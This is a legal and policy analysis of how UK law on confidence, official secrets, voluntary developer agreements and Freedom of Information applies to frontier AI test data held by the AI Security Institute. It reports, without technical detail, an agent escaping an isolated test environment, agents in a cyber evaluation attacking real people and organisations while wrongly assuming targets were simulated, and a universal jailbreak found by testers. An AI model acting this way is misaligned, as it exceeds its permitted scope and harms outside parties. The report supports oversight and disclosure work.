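# Confidentiality and disclosure of frontier AI model information held by UK public bodies

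## What a UK AI body would hold and the law it starts from

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government organisation that tests frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available. It tests them by agreement with their developers, often before release. Its staff therefore see information that developers guard closely, and they produce findings that others, from hospital IT managers to members of Parliament, may have good reason to want. Several areas of UK law govern what a public body may do with such information: the judge-made duty of confidence, statutes that forbid or permit disclosure, the criminal law on official secrets, and the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to request information from listed public authorities. Most of this law predates frontier AI and has to be applied by analogy.

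### Five kinds of information in one file

Suppose a developer gives a public body access to a new model six weeks before launch. By the end of testing, the body holds five kinds of information.

- (a) The model's existence and release date. A leak hurts the developer, since rivals can bring forward a launch or cut their prices, and it hurts investors who trade against someone in the know. Customers about to sign a contract with another supplier would like to have the date. So would people who defend critical systems and need time to prepare for better-equipped attackers.
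- (b) The body's own test scores, such as how often the model completed a simulated network intrusion. Bad results can cost the developer sales, and a high score on a dangerous task tells attackers which model to use. Buyers, insurers and other governments gain from publication, as does the public.
- (c) Safeguard designs supplied by the developer, for instance the filters that screen users' requests and the thresholds at which they trigger. Rivals could copy them and attackers could plan around them. Smaller developers and outside researchers would learn something useful. The public has a strong interest in whether a safeguard works and a much weaker one in how.
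- (d) An unfixed weakness the body found, say a form of words that reliably defeats the model's refusals. Until someone fixes it, release endangers anyone whom a misuser could reach. The developer needs to know at once, and so do other developers whose models share the flaw.
- (e) The computing power and energy used to train or run the model. From these figures a competitor can estimate the developer's costs and, roughly, the size of the model. Electricity planners and climate researchers want them, and so do officials who write rules that depend on the amount of computing used in training.

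These items stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The release date (a) stops being sensitive on launch day, and the weakness (d) loses most of its danger once users have installed a fix, but a safeguard design (c) stays sensitive for as long as the developer relies on it. Sensitivity also depends on the level of detail. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that, according to AISI test results from May, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Scores in that form are useful to readers and identify no developer. The same statement described an AI agent that exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. A tester's file can therefore contain flaws in software that is unrelated to the developer and that many other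 organisations may be running.

Ministers have treated even (a) as sensitive, though not consistently. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether AISI had received early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. But in October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, volunteered that AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

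### AISI's legal position in December 2026

No Act of Parliament sets AISI's functions or powers. It is part of a government department, which since the summer of 2026 has been the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced the transfer and the break-up of AISI's previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The fact sheet is a better authority than the institute's website, where the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still named the old department at the end of November. Narayan's autumn statements on AISI also came from the Cabinet Office. Because AISI is not a separate legal person, its file is legally the department's file.

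AISI also has no information power, meaning a legal power to make a company hand over information or give access, with a penalty for refusal. *Guardrails for growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November 2026, describes AISI as "not a regulator" and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

Whether ministers mean to change this is less clear than their latest statements suggest. Before February 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, the government promised to put it on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2025 Clark, then the responsible minister, was asked about statutory powers for AISI and replied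 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). By October 2026 Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, had argued the day before that independent evaluation should become an established requirement. Reynolds told the BBC that if a legal step left Britain without access to frontier models, "That would be counterproductive" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). His argument rests on that consequence,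 so it would weaken if the United States or the G20 adopted similar rules. The government is pursuing international agreement through its G20 presidency in 2027.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that the government had tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. This fits uneasily with Reynolds's answer. The Bill was still before Parliament at the end of November, so AISI still had to rely on consent alone.

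### Breach of confidence

A developer whose secrets escaped from AISI would probably sue for breach of confidence, a civil claim that judges developed without a statute. The usual starting point is *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)*, a High Court case of 1968 about a moped engine. Marco Coco had shared his design with a manufacturer, talks broke down, and the manufacturer brought out an engine of its own. Mr Justice Megarry set out three elements:

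1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence", which excludes anything already public.
2. The recipient obtained it in circumstances importing an obligation of confidence. The test is whether a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the other side was giving it in confidence.
3. The recipient used or disclosed it without authority, to the detriment of the person who supplied it. Megarry left open whether detriment is always necessary.

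Coco failed to get an injunction, largely because the evidence did not show which parts of the design were secret. A developer that hands over a thousand pages without marking the sensitive ones runs a similar risk.

Safeguard designs (c) easily meet the three elements. The body's test scores (b) and the weakness it found (d) fit less easily, because the developer never supplied them. The House of Lords loosened the second element in 1988 in *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2)*, the litigation over *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. Lord Goff said the duty can bind anyone who has notice that information is confidential, even if nobody confided it to them. A court would probably protect a score at least to the extent that it revealed something about the model that the developer had kept secret. Otherwise, the score is the government's own information,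 which is harder to protect. Under the same case, the Crown must show that disclosing its own secrets would damage the public interest, which a private claimant need not do.

A defendant can answer the claim by showing that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in confidence. The most instructive case for a testing body is the Court of Appeal's 1984 decision in *Lion Laboratories v Evans*. Lion made a machine that the police used to breath-test drivers. Two former employees gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on its accuracy. The company had done nothing wrong, but the court allowed publication because an unreliable machine could lead to wrongful convictions. The judges also recognised that the public interest may sometimes call for disclosure only to the police or another responsible authority, rather than to the press.

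For an AI tester, the defence therefore depends heavily on who receives the information. Warning a second developer that its model probably shares a dangerous flaw (d) has a good claim to the defence, while posting the flaw online when it can still be exploited has almost none. Officials must decide before they disclose and can learn only afterwards, from a court, whether they struck the balance correctly, so a cautious legal adviser will often advise against disclosure.

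### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are a narrower class of confidential information. Under the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Taking, using or disclosing a trade secret is unlawful when it is a breach of confidence, which the older law defines. The regulations mainly add remedies and procedures, including ways to protect the secret during a trial.

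Safeguard designs (c) fit the definition, and detailed computing figures (e) usually will if the developer has withheld them. An unannounced release date (a) can fit until launch. The weakness (d) is harder to classify. A secret flaw is valuable to an attacker, but its value to the developer lies in avoiding harm, and the public body that discovered it may be the one controlling the information. Keeping it secret is easier to defend on security grounds than as a matter of commercial property. Whether information is a trade secret also matters under FOIA, which has a separate exemption for trade secrets.

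### Information taken under compulsion

If Parliament gave an AI body an information power, the rule in *Marcel v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* would also apply. In that case, police officers had seized documents under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 during a criminal investigation, then let solicitors for a party to a private lawsuit see them. The Court of Appeal, in a judgment reported in 1992, held that a public authority may use documents seized under a statutory power only for the purposes Parliament contemplated when it granted the power, and that these did not include helping a private litigant.

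The reasoning is that compulsion overrides a person's ordinary right to keep papers private, and that the override extends only as far as its justification. On this principle, a body with power to demand safeguard designs (c) to assess safety could not pass them to officials drawing up an industrial strategy or negotiating a government software contract. It also could not pass them to a competition investigation unless the statute allowed it.

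The court in *Marcel* did accept that the police would have to produce the documents if they received a subpoena (an order to bring evidence to court), and that the owner could then object before a judge. An AI body should expect to be treated similarly. For example, authors suing a developer for copyright infringement might ask a court to order the body to produce its file.

### Ingenious Media and the strict reading of permissions

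The Supreme Court applied this thinking to the interpretation of statutes in *R (Ingenious Media Holdings) v Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (2016). In June 2012 Dave Hartnett, then the most senior tax official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gave two journalists from *The Times* an off-the-record briefing on tax avoidance. He discussed film investment schemes promoted by Ingenious Media and described its founder, Patrick McKenna, as a big risk to the revenue. The newspaper printed some of the remarks and attributed them to a senior official. Ingenious Media and McKenna sought judicial review and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

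Section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids officials to disclose information that HMRC holds in connection with its functions, but permits disclosure "for the purposes of a function" of HMRC. HMRC relied on a wide reading of that exception. It argued that talking to the press maintained good relations with journalists, conveyed the official view of avoidance schemes, and might bring in information about other schemes.

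The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Toulson began from the common law principle, for which he cited *Marcel*, that an official who receives confidential information under a legal power, or in carrying out a public duty, generally owes a duty not to use it for other purposes. Parliament can displace that duty, but not with vague general words. Section 18 therefore permitted disclosure only so far as was reasonably necessary for HMRC's primary function of collecting and managing tax. A general wish for good press relations fell far short of that. Speaking off the record did not excuse the disclosure, because the information was still passed on. Lord Toulson also held that the court had to decide for itself whether Hartnett had broken the duty, rather than ask, as the lower courts had, whether his judgment was rational.

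Developers give AISI information voluntarily, so *Marcel* in its narrow form does not apply, but Lord Toulson's words "in carrying out a public duty" are wide enough to cover that information. An AISI official who briefed a reporter about an unreleased model to improve public understanding would be in much the same position as Hartnett. If the Act creating a future statutory body described its function as evaluating models and permitted disclosure "for the purposes of its functions", a court might well hold that publishing scores (b), or warning a rival developer about a weakness (d), was not reasonably necessary for evaluation. An express function of informing the public, or of reducing risk across the industry, would make such disclosures much easier to justify.

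### How bars and gateways change the position

Section 18 is an example of a statutory bar, a provision that forbids a body to disclose information it has received. A bar usually applies because of how the body obtained the information, so nobody has to argue, as they might at common law, about whether a particular page has the quality of confidence. Breaching a bar can be a crime. For example, an HMRC official who wrongly discloses information about an identifiable taxpayer faces up to two years in prison. The flexible public interest defence from *Lion Laboratories* is not available against such a charge unless Parliament has written one into the offence. Information covered by a bar is also exempt from disclosure under FOIA, which exempts information that another Act prohibits a body from disclosing.

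An information gateway permits disclosure to a named recipient, such as the police, or for a named purpose, despite a bar or a duty of confidence. An official who wants to share information then has to decide whether the gateway's wording covers the recipient and the purpose, instead of weighing the public interest from scratch and risking that a judge disagrees. Most gateways permit disclosure without requiring it, so a body can still refuse. After *Ingenious Media*, a court may also read a loosely worded gateway more narrowly than its wording suggests.

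A gateway must also cover onward disclosure, which is when someone who received information through the gateway passes it on. Suppose an AI body sends a weakness (d) to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyber defence, and the NCSC wants to alert a hospital trust. If the statute lets the body tell the NCSC but does not cover the next step, whether the NCSC can alert the trust depends on the common law and any conditions the body attached. Conversely, if a statutory bar on disclosure binds only the original body, the information loses its statutory protection once the body shares it.

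Developers could benefit from a bar on disclosure, and they may be franker with a body whose staff risk prosecution for revealing what they learn. A bar would disadvantage everyone who would have benefited from disclosure, and the extent of that disadvantage depends heavily on how many gateways Parliament provides.

### Officials who leak

AISI's staff are already subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it an offence for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain information without lawful authority. The maximum sentence is two years' imprisonment. The Act covers only security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and information that would help people commit crimes or escape detection. For most officials, the prosecution has to prove that the disclosure was damaging, or likely to be, in a way the Act specifies.

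Commercial secrecy is not on the list. An official who leaked a release date (a) or energy figures (e) would ordinarily face dismissal and perhaps a civil claim, but no charge under the 1989 Act. Leaking the unfixed weakness (d) carries much more legal risk, because the Act covers information whose disclosure results in an offence or is likely to, and a working method for getting a model to help with cyber attacks could meet that description. Some of AISI's work may also count as security or intelligence information. Kyle (2025), writing to a Commons committee as the responsible minister, described collaboration with the national security community, including the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The international relations provisions cover material that a foreign government supplied in confidence.

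The 1989 Act contains no public interest defence. David Shayler, a former Security Service officer who had passed documents to a newspaper, argued that the right to free expression required one, but the House of Lords rejected his argument in 2002. The National Security Act 2023 also makes it an offence, with a far heavier penalty of up to 14 years' imprisonment, to disclose trade secrets without authority where there is a link to a foreign power. Selling safeguard designs (c) to a foreign intelligence service would be a clear case.

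Whistleblowing law offers more limited protection. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, an employer may not dismiss or punish a worker for making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show a listed wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or a cover-up of any of these. The protection covers civil servants but not staff of the intelligence agencies. A disclosure to the employer qualifies most easily. A disclosure to a regulator on the official list also requires a reasonable belief that the allegation is substantially true, and a disclosure to the press must meet further conditions, including that it was reasonable in all the circumstances. Workers cannot give up these rights by contract.

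An official dismissed for going to the press can occasionally win an unfair dismissal claim. In 2025 an employment tribunal found that the Foreign Office had unfairly dismissed Josie Stewart, who had given BBC journalists information about the handling of the 2021 evacuation from Kabul. The decision does not bind other tribunals, and it concerned her employment and gave no immunity from prosecution. An AISI official who exposed a developer's dangerous conduct could be legally protected against action by the Cabinet Office as employer and still have to defend a breach of confidence claim from the developer.

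Under the 1996 Act, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the person commits an offence by making it. AISI has no statutory bar on disclosure, so an official who reported that managers had concealed an alarming test score (b) could keep the protection, provided the score fell outside the Official Secrets Act. If AISI were under a bar like HMRC's, the same report to an outsider could be a crime and so lose its protection, unless Parliament added a gateway for it.

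## The AI Security Institute's voluntary agreements with developers

AISI cannot compel developers to share models or documents, so it receives them on terms the developers will accept. Those terms can settle questions that the general law leaves open, such as who controls a test score, how long a safeguard design stays secret and who reads a draft report before publication. The government has published memoranda with three leading developers, but they contain almost nothing on these points.

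### The published memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time, signed all three memoranda in 2025. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services and economic growth. On testing, the two sides agreed only to continue their research collaboration, through AISI, on AI's capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, adds that the work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, has the firmest wording. Under this memorandum, which runs for 36 months, Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access" to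 its frontier models.

None of the three texts governs the confidentiality of what a developer hands over or the publication of what AISI finds. The closest provision is a paragraph in the Google DeepMind text that requires the parties to follow data protection law and to make a separate agreement before they process personal data between them. That paragraph would matter if Google supplied users' conversations, but it would not cover a safeguard design (c) or a release date (a).

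All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so AISI could not sue under them if a company stopped cooperating. They are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. The phrase is common in documents of this kind, so it does not prove that such contracts exist, but a company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a written promise of secrecy.

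In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan replied that the full details were in the memoranda. The memoranda contain no such targets for AISI's work, so Parliament cannot learn from them how many models AISI should see, how early it should see them or what it may report. Narayan added that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed "dozens" of vulnerabilities found through the collaboration before releasing their models. This information is useful and reveals no individual weakness (d), but it does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies left unfixed.

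Google DeepMind also has a research memorandum with AISI itself. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promised shared access to data and ideas, and joint publications. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described sharing proprietary models as well. A company whose researchers co-author a paper will see it before publication. Working jointly is a sensible way to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, one of the agreed topics, but it would be a poor way to judge the company's own product.

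### The unpublished testing terms

The terms on which AISI tests models are not public, though anyone may request them under FOIA. The best available evidence of what a developer is likely to want comes from contracts with private testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from several of these. They cannot be taken as AISI's terms, because OpenAI describes its work with AISI separately and the tester in the extracts is a supplier, whom OpenAI normally offers to pay. A government with expertise to offer in classified subjects may also bargain harder than a small research group.

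The extracts do show how much a contract can change. Under one, OpenAI's confidential information includes the outputs of its unreleased models and any work the tester produced using them. A similar clause in an AISI agreement would make AISI's own test scores (b), whose status is otherwise doubtful, the developer's confidential information. The tester must also submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and OpenAI checks it for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Another extract makes the terms of the contract confidential too.

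These duties have limits. In one extract, most information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The tester may disclose what the law or a court requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets the company take part in the proceedings. The same extract exempts research results from a version of the model that OpenAI has made generally available. A tester with a worrying pre-release score could therefore repeat the test on the public version after launch and publish that result, but it could not warn anyone beforehand. The exemption would not apply to a model that the company supplies only to selected customers.

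### What AISI publishes

AISI set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. This is a good reason, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. The policy does not specify who decides what counts as sensitive or whether developers have a right to review drafts.

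AISI published its first results in May 2024. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that AISI had tested five leading models and identified them only by colours, such as red and purple. Readers could learn that safeguards were generally weak, but not which products to avoid. AISI has since become more willing to name models, at least in some circumstances.

**Mythos 5, August and October 2026.** AISI's most revealing publication about a named model arose from an accident during its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had given AI agents a hacking challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action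 against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later reported that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. If the two counts cover the same incident in the same way, all the other models together were responsible in one of their 79 runs. A buyer choosing between models would find that comparison far more useful than the total of 10 in 122, although a single challenge is a weak basis for ranking products.

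On 23 October AISI followed up with a study of why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

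AISI decided to make both disclosures, and Anthropic published its own account on the same day as AISI's October study. The timing shows that Anthropic knew the study was coming, but not that it had a right to change it, and Anthropic describes AISI's report as independent. The August report is less typical than it looks, because AISI had to explain a security incident in which its own agents had targeted outsiders, and could hardly have kept quiet about that to spare a developer. AISI would face much less pressure to publish an ordinary bad score, with no victims outside the laboratory.

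The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws together two years of AISI's testing, but its headline findings either pool results across models or leave the models unnamed. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break the newer model's safeguards. A minister can learn from this that safeguards can improve quickly, but a hospital can't use it to choose between the two models because they are not named.

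AISI chose what went into the report. It is not public whether developers saw a draft, but pooling the results gives them less reason to demand one, because a figure that doesn't identify a company is unlikely to reveal its secrets. Developers get more detailed results from the same tests, while the report gives the public only trends. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI and the companies use the test findings to strengthen the models' safeguards.

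**Joint work on safeguards, September 2025.** OpenAI and Anthropic have let AISI examine closely guarded material. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* drew on accounts the two companies had posted on their websites. OpenAI said it had given the British government prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. AISI used them between May and August to test whether people could misuse GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological harm.

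Anthropic gave British and American testers access to its Claude models and to the classifier it uses to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals. The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and it was serious enough that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it. Readers learned about the failure and the rebuild without learning how to repeat the attack, which they did not need to know.

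Each developer chose what to disclose about its own product in these accounts, so the question of whether it reviewed the text beforehand does not arise. The companies deserve some credit for reporting failures, but they did so after fixing them and presented them as examples of successful cooperation. Outsiders cannot compare the published failures with the unpublished ones. OpenAI's general practice leaves similar room for choice. In questionnaire answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks.

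### Sharing results with the American institute

AISI's closest foreign partner is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In an early account of its work, AISI reported that the two institutes had signed a memorandum and begun joint testing. In late 2024 they published joint reports that named the models tested, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

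Joint testing avoids most confidentiality problems, because the developer gives AISI and CAISI access directly and knows that they will share findings. Disclosure is harder when AISI alone finds a weakness and wants to tell CAISI. AISI has no statutory information gateway, so it needs the developer's consent or a good public interest defence. An English court would also have little control over what an American agency did with the information afterwards.

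The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK, the wider technology agreement between the two countries, does not solve this. Its passage on the two institutes covers standards for measuring AI models, a better understanding of what the most advanced ones can do, and staff exchanges. It creates no duty to pass on individual test results. CAISI may well share a great deal in practice, but the UK depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

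### Claude Mythos 5.1

Both kinds of goodwill came into question in September 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had (relayed in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

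The reason is less certain. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The quoted statement does not explain who had insisted on the restriction. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

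*Politico* gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan notes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request was consistent with US actions earlier that summer. In June the US had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5, and Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was choosing which companies could use new models.

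The British official confirmed the request, but this does not establish that the request was why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, which had come out more than three weeks before the report. *Politico* cited that model when it wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but Anthropic declined to comment. A senior US official told *Politico* that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first, yet Jones reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic withheld its own. The Americans may have already finished reviewing Astra, or they may have applied the policy less evenly than the official suggested. The White House request is still the most likely explanation, though Anthropic's own choices may have contributed.

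Some readers suspected that Anthropic had excluded AISI in reprisal for its embarrassing report on Mythos 5, published only four weeks before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned the report and the launch together in its headline, but noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to AISI's findings. No evidence of a connection has emerged since, and the coordinated publications in October make a serious falling-out less likely. Anthropic was also still willing to give some outsiders access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that on 9 September the company promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Semafor also described a fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier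 models.

By late September the problem seemed to be spreading. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presented the White House request as AISI's second setback within a month. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, said that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately responded to requests for comment.

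Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access "was restored" after 17 days, which is the interval between the two newspaper reports. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, and permission to share a model does not oblige a company to share it. The paper's broader conclusion, that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, does not depend on the 17-day figure.

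The episode was about access, and the American official's stated reason was that the companies were American and the US should go first. None of the explanations on record involves a leak by AISI or a complaint about its handling of secrets. A stricter British secrecy law would not have met the US demand to go first, because even a perfectly discreet foreign tester would still have had to wait. Secrecy matters only indirectly, because a government that wants time to protect its own systems has a reason to limit how many people know what a new model can do. That reason would apply to AISI however well it kept confidences.

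### Does confidentiality keep developers cooperating?

The case for confidentiality starts with how easily developers can refuse access. If AISI published everything it saw, a cautious company would probably still let it test the finished product, which any customer can do, but would withhold prototypes and models without safeguards. Access to those materials makes government testing worthwhile. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded from the joint work that deeper access could help testers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. The universal jailbreak is a good example.

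On this view, the public benefits from secret testing even if it never reads the results, because developers fix flaws before anyone can exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessors are especially useful in specialised or classified fields, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. Such work would be hard to do if everything had to be published.

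This argument is persuasive for safeguard designs (c) and unfixed weaknesses (d). It is much weaker for test scores (b) once a model is on sale, because the developer then has no launch to protect and anyone with an account can run similar tests. One of OpenAI's contracts with private testers already allows some publication of this kind. The company's remaining interest is mostly an understandable wish to avoid bad publicity, which the law of confidence does not protect for its own sake.

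AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to future models, so it may soften what it publishes about current ones. Its staff know which findings will irritate the people who decide whether to grant that access. Even if no developer makes a threat, an official can leave out a name, pool a result with others or let the developer announce the findings first, and each choice will seem reasonable at the time. Outsiders see only the "select portion" that AISI releases, so they cannot check whether it is a fair sample. This most affects people who have to choose between products, because they need named comparisons and AISI publishes few of them.

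The reports on Mythos 5 are the best evidence against this worry. AISI publicly described harmful behaviour within a week of discovering it, then published a critical study that named the model, and Anthropic kept working with the institute. This shows that AISI can be candid and still keep a developer's cooperation, at least after an incident too serious to hide. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence for discretion than it may seem, because the known facts suggest that the reason lay in Washington rather than in the August report.

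Developers may also change their terms for reasons other than secrecy. OpenAI announced a review of its own approach after cyber evaluations by outside testers went wrong, including one in which a misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet. A company in that position might reasonably ask for tighter security, and AISI could agree without promising to publish any less. But in a private negotiation, the company could ask for both tighter security and less publication, and the public would not know which restrictions were meant to prevent harm and which to protect the company from criticism.

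## Freedom of Information requests for frontier model information

AISI has not published its testing terms or most of its results, but anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives people a right to information, so a public body needs an applicable exemption to refuse a request. For many exemptions, it must also show that withholding the information serves the public interest better than releasing it.

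### The route of a request

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* applies to public bodies listed in its first schedule, to others that ministers designate and to companies wholly owned by the public sector. The list includes every government department. AISI is legally part of the Cabinet Office, so a request for AISI's records is a request to that department.

Anyone can make a request, including a rival developer or a foreign journalist. A written request needs a name, an address and a description of the information, but no reason. Release to one person counts in law as release to everyone, so officials cannot use FOIA to give a researcher a document on condition that it stays private.

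The right covers only information the body holds, excluding anything it holds purely on someone else's behalf. If AISI's testers read a safeguard specification on a developer's own system and take no copy, the Cabinet Office may hold only their notes. A developer worried about FOIA therefore has a practical reason to show testers documents instead of sending copies.

The body must reply promptly and within 20 working days. If it relies on a qualified exemption (one that depends on the public interest), it must name the exemption by that deadline but may take a further reasonable time to weigh the arguments.

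Central government can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, equivalent to three and a half days of one person's time finding and extracting the information. In *FOI2025/08916* (2025), the Department for Culture, Media and Sport refused on cost a request for every current and former agreement with 14 companies, two of them Anthropic companies, and suggested asking about two or three suppliers instead. A request for everything AISI holds on Claude would probably also exceed the limit, but a request for its current testing agreement with Anthropic should not.

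A requester who is refused normally asks the body to review its decision, then complains to the Information Commissioner (ICO), the independent regulator. The Commissioner issues a decision notice, which can order release. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts, and then to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. If a body ignores a notice, the Commissioner can refer the matter to the High Court, which can treat the failure as contempt of court.

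The developer cannot appeal against a notice, because the Act gives that right only to the requester and the public body, but it can ask to join an appeal that one of them has brought. The Act also requires an official code of practice to cover consultation with people whose interests a release would affect. The Cabinet Office would therefore normally ask for the developer's views before releasing information, though it does not have to accept them.

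A Cabinet minister or the Attorney General can veto an order against a government department within 20 working days by certifying, on reasonable grounds, that the department was entitled to refuse. The Supreme Court narrowed this power in 2015 in *R (Evans) v Attorney General*, a case about letters that the then Prince of Wales had written to ministers. The Attorney General had vetoed a tribunal's order to release the letters, and the court quashed the veto. Three of the seven judges held that a minister could not override a tribunal merely because he weighed the same material differently. The veto would cover a separate statutory AI body only if ministers designated the body for that purpose.

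Timing matters most for a release date (a). Suppose a request arrives on the first day of a six-week test. The reply is due two weeks before launch, when the date is still sensitive, and any complaint will probably reach the Commissioner after the launch has made the date public. A refusal can still be lawful, because the Upper Tribunal decided in *Montague v Information Commissioner* (2022) that the public interest must be judged at the time the body made its decision. A requester who wants pre-release test scores (b) should therefore send a new request after launch instead of relying only on an appeal against the first refusal.

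### The exemptions and their tests

Ten exemptions matter most for frontier model information. The table gives the test for each and the part of AISI's file where it is most likely to apply.

| Section | Test | Public interest test? | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22A (research) | The information comes from continuing research that is due to lead to a published report, and early release would be likely to harm the research, a participant or the public body | Yes | Unfinished scores (b) |
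| 23 (security bodies) | A listed security body supplied the information, or it relates to one | No | Work with the NCSC |
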